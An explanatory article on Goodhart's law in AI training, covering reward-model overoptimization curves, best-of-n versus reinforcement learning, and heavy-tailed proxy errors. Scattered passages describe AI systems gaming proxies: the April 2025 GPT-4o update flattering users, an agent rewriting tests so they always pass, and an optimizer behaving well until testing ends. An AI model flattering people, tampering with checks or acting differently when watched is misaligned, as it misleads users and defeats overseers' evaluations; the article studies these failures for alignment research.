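# Extrapolating Goodhart measurements from weak optimizers to far stronger ones

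## What is Goodhart's law, and what would it mean to extrapolate it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people start to optimize it. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Other scholars had similar ideas around the same time, and Campbell's law, which concerns the corruption of social indicators, is probably older. Machine learning researchers adopted Goodhart's law because they train AI systems to raise scores that seldom measure exactly what the researchers want.

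OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is a typical case. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. The clicks were only part of the cause, because the update included several other changes, and OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held the flattery in check. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had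 liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

The clicks were a proxy, a measurable score that someone optimizes in place of the goal it is meant to stand for. The optimizer is whatever searches for high scores, which can be a training algorithm, a sampling rule, an AI model or a crowd of people. Developers use proxies because goals are hard to check. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of judging how helpful or accurate an answer is, which takes a person time and care. The company's researchers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the proxy.

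Measuring the goal as well as the proxy is expensive when it relies on human judges, so experimenters commonly replace the judges with a third model, the "gold" reward, which they hide from the optimizer. They can then measure the goal at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and acknowledge that it doesn't capture any gap between the gold reward and what people want.

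Overoptimization is the regime in which raising the proxy further lowers the goal. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. In overoptimization, the problem is relying too much on the score itself. The distinction is not sharp, and Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further optimization does nothing for the goal and strong when it harms the goal, as in overoptimization.

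An exploit is a way to score high on the proxy without serving the goal. Suppose a programming agent earns points for each automated test its code passes, and the goal is a working program. Rewriting the tests so that they always pass is an exploit, and researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system does something like this. A more mundane exploit is writing longer answers than necessary. A reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

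### Pushing on a proxy, and measuring the push

Most experiments use one of two optimizers. The simpler one is best-of-n sampling, in which the researcher draws n answers to the same question from a language model (the base policy), scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, so all the optimization comes from choosing among answers it would have produced anyway, some of them rarely.

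Reinforcement learning changes the model. The training program gives the model a question, scores its answers with the proxy, and adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced. After many rounds, the model may readily give answers that the base policy would almost never have given.

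To plot the goal against the amount of optimization, researchers need a number for that amount. The usual choice is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimized behavior has moved from the base policy. If $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $\pi$ the optimized one, then

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer $x$ is under the optimized policy than under the base policy, averaged over answers from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the optimized policy gives only answers from a set that the base policy hits once in a thousand tries, and keeps their relative frequencies the same, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

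For best-of-n sampling there is an exact formula. Rank all the answers that the base policy can give by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of them that a given answer beats. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws crowds toward the top, with density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

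provided no two answers tie. That comes to 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Each further nat costs nearly three times as many samples, so OpenAI regards the method as suitable only for small amounts of optimization and turns to reinforcement learning for more.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the score, such as in its choice of synonyms, and accumulate nats without any change in proxy or goal. A small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding very few nats. Ten nats of best-of-n sampling therefore don't represent the same amount of optimization as ten nats of reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization that different algorithms apply.

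### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had set out earlier in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest proxy value also selects for favorable error. Height helps in basketball, for example, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably lose to the best player, who may be much shorter. This effect occurs whenever the proxy and goal differ at all, and it is the most benign form of Goodhart's law. When the goal and error are independent and normally distributed, the goal keeps rising with the proxy on average, but more slowly. Its share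 of each gain is the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, the goal rises half as much as the proxy. Because noise in this model never makes the goal fall, Gao and colleagues infer that when the goal does fall as the proxy rises, either the errors have another distribution or another mechanism is at work.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which people observed the correlation. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a small mathematical example. Suppose a proxy and a goal are correlated and follow a joint bell curve around zero, and that nothing outside a large circle around the center is possible. If you draw k points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, its goal value at first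 rises with k, because the two are correlated. With enough draws, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle's edge with the highest possible proxy value, where the goal value is zero, the same as the average. Someone who tried only modest values of k would see the goal value rise and never see it fall.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play basketball well and takes up basketball, which does not make them taller. Choosing people who already play well would work as a way to find tall people, since good players are taller as a group.

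In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims makes the proxy come out high. For example, aspiring basketball professionals can lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reader's response to the post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, since Goodhart was writing about attempts to control an economy, and selection on a noisy measure is an older statistical problem. The taxonomy is still useful here because its mechanisms seem to require different amounts of optimization. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they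 act in, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger. Weak optimization may show no sign that a proxy will break down at an extreme. Adversarial failures are even harder to see early, because an adversary has reason to behave well until the test is over, and one that arises from the system's own search does not exist until the search is strong enough to produce it. The paper offers this ordering as a rough generalization and supports it with argument, not measurements. If it is even approximately right, experiments on weak optimizers will mostly record the milder mechanisms.

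### Three different predictions

"More optimization" can mean several things, and a measurement that supports a prediction about one of them may be worthless for another.

Extrapolation can mean predicting the effect of a larger search budget. A researcher who has measured best-of-n sampling up to n = 1,000 may want to know what happens at n = 100,000, or one who has trained for a thousand steps may want to know about ten thousand. The base policy, the proxy and the algorithm stay the same, and only the number of attempts goes up. The prediction continues a curve, which is one of the intended uses of the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their data. It can be wrong, as the circle example shows, but anyone who can afford the larger budget can check it directly.

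Extrapolation can also mean applying measurements from one algorithm to another on the same model. Best-of-n sampling needs no training and is easy to analyze, so a developer might measure with it and then train with reinforcement learning. To use those measurements, the developer needs a scale for comparing the two methods, and KL divergence is a poor one. The proxy score is another candidate, since both methods are used to raise it. But the same score could come with different amounts of harm if the two methods reach it through different kinds of answers.

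A stronger optimizer can also mean a more capable one, which can find or do things in a single attempt that the weaker one could not. For example, a programming agent that has no idea how the scoring program works will almost never tamper with it, so a curve measured on that agent contains no trace of tampering. Its successor may understand the scoring program very well. Whether a weak model with an enormous budget can stand in for a strong one is disputed, so the equivalence can't be assumed. Gao and colleagues do not expect their data to capture adversarial effects, because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They think it plausible that such effects cause abrupt changes that break their trends, and they advise caution in extrapolating.

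The confusion can lead to opposite errors. A reader may take smooth curves from a fixed set of models as reassurance about far stronger systems. A skeptic may dismiss the curves altogether, even though they may work well for deciding how long to run next week's training.

Developers want to know before release how far they can optimize against a reward model without leaving users worse off. Extrapolation matters even more for the systems people worry about most, because those systems do not exist yet. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that nobody should directly test the claim that AI might wipe out humanity unless they are already confident it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any danger. Claims about much stronger optimizers therefore rest on theory and on measurements of weaker ones.

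Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the danger is real, and they distinguish two easily confused claims. The first is that virtually any goal specification leads to extinction when an optimizer pursues it to the extreme. The second is quantitative and concerns how much optimization it takes before harm occurs, and how that amount depends on the goal. The first claim could be true even if every system anyone builds stays well short of that extreme, and a proxy could fail badly in practice even if the claim is false.

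## Do fitted overoptimization curves hold beyond the data they were fitted to?

To estimate how much they can optimize a proxy before the goal suffers, researchers can measure the goal at several modest amounts of optimization, fit a formula to the measurements and extend the curve. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and later researchers have reused their formulas and tried to explain them.

Their gold reward model has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and their proxies have between 3 million and 3 billion. To train the proxies, they had the gold model score pairs of answers to the same question and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for validation. They left out two proxies below 3 million parameters, which did barely better than chance and fell off the trend. The base policy was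 a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations. They optimized it against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the average gold score along the way.

The formulas use a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. With gold scores shifted so that the base policy averages zero, the two fits are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

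Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.) The reinforcement learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its height is $\beta$ times that distance. The best-of-n curve falls back to the base policy's level at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at $e$ (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

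The constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ works for every size and only $\beta$ changes, falling as the proxy grows, which moves the peak further out. A developer could therefore estimate the peak for a proxy size that nobody has trained. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, and more data helped above that, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the constants change with the amount of data.

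Gao and colleagues read $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. A commenter on their LessWrong post doubted that the effects separate so neatly. They replied that some regressional effects do separate cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry". Their reading matters for extrapolation even if the effects don't separate neatly. If $\beta$ reflects failures that appear as the search leaves familiar territory, its fitted value can only reflect failures that the search has already begun to reach.

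### From 1,000 samples to 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and report that the formula, with its constants fitted only to the smaller range, predicted the results accurately. This tests the formula better than fitting it to all the data would, because someone who picks a formula after seeing all the data can usually find one that works.

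How far it reached depends on the scale. The exact formula for best-of-n divergence gives these distances:

| Samples per question (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| 50 billion | 23.6 | 4.86 |

Sixty times as many samples increased $d$ by only 30 percent. Doubling $d$ would have taken about 50 billion samples per question. Half of the original data's range of $d$ lies below $n = 11$.

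Many smooth curves look like a parabola over a short enough stretch, so a good forecast 30 percent beyond the fitted range is modest evidence that the curve is a parabola further out. The parabola must eventually fail because it falls without limit. With a cap on length, best-of-n sampling chooses from finitely many answers, each with a finite gold score, so the gold score can't fall without limit.

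This may not matter much to someone who uses best-of-n sampling. Nobody is going to draw 50 billion answers to each question, and a forecast that holds up to n = 60,000 already covers most realistic budgets. The forecast is for the average gold score, since the score for any single question jumps around as n grows. Within those limits, and with the same policy and proxy, the extrapolation seems trustworthy.

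In reinforcement learning, a policy can reach a larger $d$ with relatively little extra training. Without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is also weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted its constants to the low-divergence part of each run and compared the result with the rest, but they had already used extrapolation quality to choose among formulas, so the comparison isn't an independent check.

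### Where the formulas break

One rejected candidate was $d(\alpha - \beta\log(1+d))$. It behaves better near $d = 0$, where its slope is $\alpha$ and the chosen formula's slope is infinite, but it extrapolated substantially worse. The two formulas differ mainly at small distances, since $\log(1+d)$ and $\log d$ are nearly equal once $d$ is large (2.40 against 2.30 at $d = 10$). But the constants are fitted to data from small distances, and errors in the constants affect the rest of the curve. Gao and colleagues also tried a power law, $d(\alpha - \beta d^\gamma)$. The fitted $\gamma$ was small, which makes the power law almost the same as the logarithm, so they kept the simpler formula.

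The infinite slope produces nonsense if one takes it literally. Suppose a developer divides training into $k$ rounds, trains a new reward model on fresh feedback before each round, and covers a distance $d/k$ in each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

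The last term grows without limit as $k$ increases, so under the formula, enough tiny rounds would produce any gold score. Gao and colleagues point out that the result can hold only up to some maximum $k$, and they expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance, but they did not determine either limit. It is plausible that fresh feedback helps, but the estimated size of the benefit comes from the small-distance part of the curve, where they trust the formula least.

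They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It looked close to a straight line in $d$ for best-of-n sampling, but a straight line did not fit well, and the formulas they used for the gold score gave values that were too low when extended to larger divergences. This is a practical problem because a developer who trains against a reward model sees the proxy score at every step but usually has no gold score. If the proxy score were predictable, a departure from the forecast could at least warn the developer that something new was happening.

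These results all come from one setting, OpenAI's InstructGPT training environment, although Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in a second, WebGPT. Their gold and proxy models share an architecture, and they note that correlation between reward models may make the synthetic setting unlike real training with human judges. Their warning about adversarial effects also applies.

### The same hump without a reward model

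Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same curve in methods that don't use a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model on pairs of answers that people have compared, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The change in an answer's probability in effect serves as its score, so the model never optimizes against an outside one.

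They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the model diverged further from its starting point. Many runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

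So the hump is not peculiar to OpenAI's setup. The formula for it is harder to pin down. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula halved the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, however, did about as well, and that is the shape that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling. Here is how the two formulas compare when both are scaled to have the same peak:

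| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −8 | −1.5 |

Near the peak, the curves differ by about a tenth of the peak's height. If the best win rate is 20 percentage points above the starting one, the curves differ by 2 points halfway to the peak. A win rate measured on 256 posts, as in this experiment, has a standard error of about 3 points, so such data can't reliably separate them. At twice the peak distance, one formula predicts that the whole gain is lost and the other that most of it remains. Neither can be right very far out, since both eventually predict win rates below zero.

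*RePO* (2025), which proposes a related training method, also uses the formula $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, but bases $d$ on the average margin by which the model favors preferred answers over rejected ones, rather than on KL divergence. If the same two-constant formula fits with either quantity, a good fit is weak evidence that KL divergence is the right measure of optimization.

Rafailov and colleagues also explain why a model can go wrong on answers that are absent from its training data. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. The training objective is satisfied if the model gives those two answers equal probability. A model that splits its choices evenly between them satisfies it, but so does a model that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.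 Real preference data leave a vast number of answers unjudged, so the objective does not determine how probable they become. When the researchers trained a small network on a toy version of this problem with a single comparison, it moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. Statistics that are easy to compute during training gave little warning. For two of the three methods, the accuracy of the model's implicit scores had almost no relation to its win rate, and for the third the relation came from model size alone.

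### How much the amount of feedback buys

The missing rule for training data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026. They start from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability $p$. Judges compare $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without regard to their rewards, and the optimized policy may move at most $K$ nats from a base policy whose choices have nothing to do with the rewards. The average gain in gold reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

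$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines a limit from the search budget with a limit from the data. For the search budget, a standard inequality from information theory gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and minimizing the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. For the data limit, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given question. Every other answer looks average, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those $2pM$, and the highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

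Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure that comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when both the budget and the data are large. They conclude that $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 more nats. The rule is less helpful for setting the initial budget, because $p$ is a stylized quantity that a developer can't easily measure.

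Gao and colleagues had suspected deeper theoretical reasons for their formulas, and had used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. The bound gives a reason for the curve's initial rise in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, but not for its later fall. It limits what the best possible policy can gain, so it levels off once the data run out, whereas a real policy that keeps optimizing a flawed proxy gets worse. A developer can use the bound to estimate how high the peak might be, but not how much damage optimizing past it would do.

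The experiments test how the height of the peak depends on $M$. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 sampled answers each, and took the highest average gold score over the values of n that they tried. (At n = 8,192, $d$ is about 2.83, less than Gao and colleagues reached.) They repeated the exercise with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, and with "tilting", which gives every sampled answer a weight that rises with its proxy score instead of picking only the top one. For each setting, they fitted $a + b f(M)$ to ten proxies using four choices of $f$. The fits below are a selection, and the numbers are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit accounts for:

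| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, the difference between the two is not statistically significant, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. With exact labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits significantly better for the larger proxies, which is some support for the theory. The theory's assumptions hold only loosely. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four questions, and none closely followed a bell curve.

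The near tie arises because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. If we draw both through the same points at M = 600 and M = 300,000, and call the rise between those points one unit, they differ by at most about 4 percent of that unit in between. At 3 million comparisons, ten times the most used in the experiment, the total rise since M = 600 is 1.30 units for $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 1.37 for $\log M$. At 30 billion, 100,000 times the most used, the rises are 2.33 and 2.85 units, so the $\log M$ curve has risen about a fifth more.

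That is a mild disagreement for a long extrapolation, and a developer deciding whether to buy ten times more feedback can ignore it. Both curves grow slowly, so they stay close. The two formulas for the hump diverge much sooner, because what matters there is how fast the gold score falls after the peak. Choosing the wrong formula therefore matters more for forecasts beyond the peak than for forecasts of its height.

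### When the early data contain no warning

The earlier cases required choosing among curves that agree where there are data. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes a harder case, in which different features of the proxy control the early and late parts of the curve. On questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-n sampling succeeds when the highest proxy score among the right answers beats the highest among the wrong ones. Going from one sample to two helps if a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. With very many samples, only the extreme upper tails of the two groups' scores matter.

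The two conditions are independent, so four patterns are possible: steady improvement, steady decline, a dip followed by recovery, and a rise followed by collapse. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a rise followed by collapse occurs when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more.

When a policy answers by choosing the sample with the highest proxy score out of n, its accuracy at small n may be a poor guide to its accuracy at large n. For example, let half of the base policy's answers be right, and let proxy scores be normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and a mean of 0 for wrong ones. If the wrong answers' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 63 percent at n = 2 and approaches 100 percent as n grows. If their standard deviation is 1.2, accuracy is 62 percent at n = 2 but eventually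 approaches zero.

Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up. Writing $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ for the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' scores, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for those of the wrong answers, they get

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

This is a rough estimate of where the crossover happens, and accuracy need not peak exactly there. In the example, the estimate is about 270,000 samples if the standard deviation for the wrong answers is 1.2 and about 260 if it is 1.3, so an error of 0.1 in one standard deviation changes the forecast about a thousandfold.

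They turn the formula into an early-stopping rule that needs no answer key. The rule fits two bell curves to the proxy scores of the sampled answers, treats the group with the higher average as the right answers, and computes $n^\star$ from the fit. They report that experiments on synthetic data and real reward model scores are consistent with the theory. But the rule infers the far tail from the bulk of the scores by assuming that the tail has the shape of a bell curve. A few rare wrong answers with very high proxy scores would violate that assumption, and a small sample would probably contain none of them.

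## What does theory say happens under unlimited optimization?

A theorist assumes something about how the proxy relates to the goal and derives what must happen as optimization grows without limit, rather than measuring a curve and extending it. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption, which usually concerns answers that weak optimizers never reach. For each result, it therefore matters whether a small experiment could show that the assumption is false.

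### Noise alone does not make the goal fall

The simplest assumption is the one behind regressional Goodhart, that the proxy equals the goal plus unrelated noise. Let $X$ be an answer's goal value and $Z$ the error, with averages $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Z$. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the average goal value among answers with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mu_X + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,(s - \mu_X - \mu_Z).$$

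The goal's share of each gain in the proxy is always positive, so the average goal value never falls as the proxy rises. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an average proxy score of about 5.4 and an average goal value of 2.7. With an error-free proxy, the average goal value would be 3.9. Noise reduces the gain from selection, but increasing the sample to 100,000 answers still raises the average goal value to 3.1.

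Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for any other error distribution, provided the error stays within a narrow range. An experimenter can estimate the fraction easily, because under these assumptions it equals the square of the correlation between proxy and goal among random answers. The shape of the extremes is much harder to check, since random answers seldom reach them.

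Independence between the goal and the error matters less here than one might expect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models them as correlated bell curves with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. At high proxy thresholds, the average goal value grows like $\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$ times the threshold. This factor is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be large when the goal is low. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the average goal value falls by a quarter of a point for every point the threshold rises. But in that case the goal and the proxy are negatively correlated before any optimization, and even a small sample of random answers would show it.

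El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask the stricter question of whether the proxy still separates better answers from worse ones among those that score highest. Suppose the correlation over all answers is 0.99. If the error follows a bell curve, the proxy remains informative until one selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the error has a thick enough tail, they find that selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. The correlation is the same in both cases, so measuring it does not tell a developer which limit applies.

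### One exploit in a million

A proxy can look excellent throughout the measured range and then fail. Suppose the goal values of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy scores these answers perfectly. One answer in a million is an exploit, with a goal value of 0, the same as an average answer, but a proxy score above that of every ordinary answer.

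Best-of-n sampling returns the best ordinary answer unless an exploit turns up among the n samples, in which case it returns the exploit. If $m_n$ is the average highest value among n draws from the bell curve, the average goal value is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \, m_n.$$

The first factor, the chance that none of the samples is an exploit, stays close to 1 until $n$ approaches a million, while $m_n$ grows slowly throughout. In the table, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the fitted formulas.

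| Samples (n) | Distance d | Chance of an exploit | Goal if there were no exploits | Actual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.01% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1% | 3.85 | 3.81 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 10% | 4.38 | 3.97 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 63% | 4.86 | 1.79 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | over 99.99% | 5.30 | 0.00 |

The goal peaks at about 4.0 near n = 50,000. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 would see it still rising, only 0.04 below where it would be without exploits. Sampling error on 128 test questions would be about that large. Fitting the best-of-n formula $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ to the values at n = 100 and n = 10,000 gives a slightly negative $\beta$, so the fitted curve never peaks and reaches 5.2 at ten million samples.

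The average is a poor way to detect the problem. At n = 10,000 on a thousand questions, about ten of the winning answers would be exploits, and someone could spot them by reading the winners with the most extreme scores. This only works if the exploits look wrong to the reader and the experiment is large enough to produce some. Methods for forecasting rare failures address the second condition.

The KL divergence at which the exploit becomes common depends on the optimizer. Best-of-10,000 has a divergence of 8.2 nats and returns the exploit 1 percent of the time. Once reinforcement learning has sampled the exploit, it can raise only the probability of that answer. A policy that gives the exploit half the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy has a divergence of only 6.2 nats. A divergence limit that looked cautious in the best-of-n data would therefore allow this policy.

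The example also shows that a result about the limit can mislead in practice. Suppose every exploit has a proxy score of exactly 10. Ordinary answers sometimes score higher, so with enough samples the best of them would beat the exploits, and the goal value would climb past 10 and keep rising. The proxy is therefore technically harmless under unlimited optimization. But this recovery would take more than $10^{23}$ samples, and any realistic number of samples above a million would yield mostly exploits.

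The example is deliberately harsh, with one kind of exploit and no warning signs. A real proxy probably has many flaws, some rarer than others. If the common ones do some harm first, the goal's value starts to fall earlier and more gently. Experiments would have to show whether real exploits appear gradually or suddenly.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers who train with reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The training program then maximizes

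$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the policy stays among the kinds of answers on which the proxy is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

Let $\bar{F}(x)$ be the chance that a random quantity exceeds $x$. The quantity is heavy-tailed if

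$$\frac{\bar{F}(x)}{e^{-rx}} \to \infty \ \text{ as } x \text{ grows, whatever the rate } r > 0,$$

which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Bell curves are light-tailed. A quantity that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ is heavy-tailed.

Their main theorem concerns a base policy whose proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average. For any target score, however high, and any divergence, however small, there is a policy that exceeds the target and stays within that divergence. To build one, choose a very high score $t$ and make the policy give answers above $t$ with probability $c/t$, leaving everything else in its original proportions. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, and the divergence is roughly

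$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar{F}(t)}.$$

If $c = 10$ and $t$ = 1 million, the policy gives one extreme answer in every 100,000. If the chance of exceeding $t$ under the base policy is $1/t^3$, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the divergence is 10 nats. As $t$ increases further, the first divergence approaches zero and the second stays at about 10 nats. With a heavy tail, a policy can therefore reach a very high average score with almost no divergence from the base policy.

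Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed quantity can't move far from its average under a tiny divergence. So if the goal is light-tailed, a policy of this kind has a huge proxy score but about the same goal value as the base policy. They call this outcome "catastrophic", even though the goal value doesn't fall toward minus infinity. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, which presents earlier results on the same question, compares the term to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill without becoming worse than random at it.

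If the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then the goal value under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. The same division appears in a simpler model where the optimizer accepts only answers above a proxy threshold. When the sum of two independent quantities is very large and one has a much heavier tail, that one almost always accounts for the size of the sum, and the other takes an ordinary value. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail, and optimization stays useful when the goal does.

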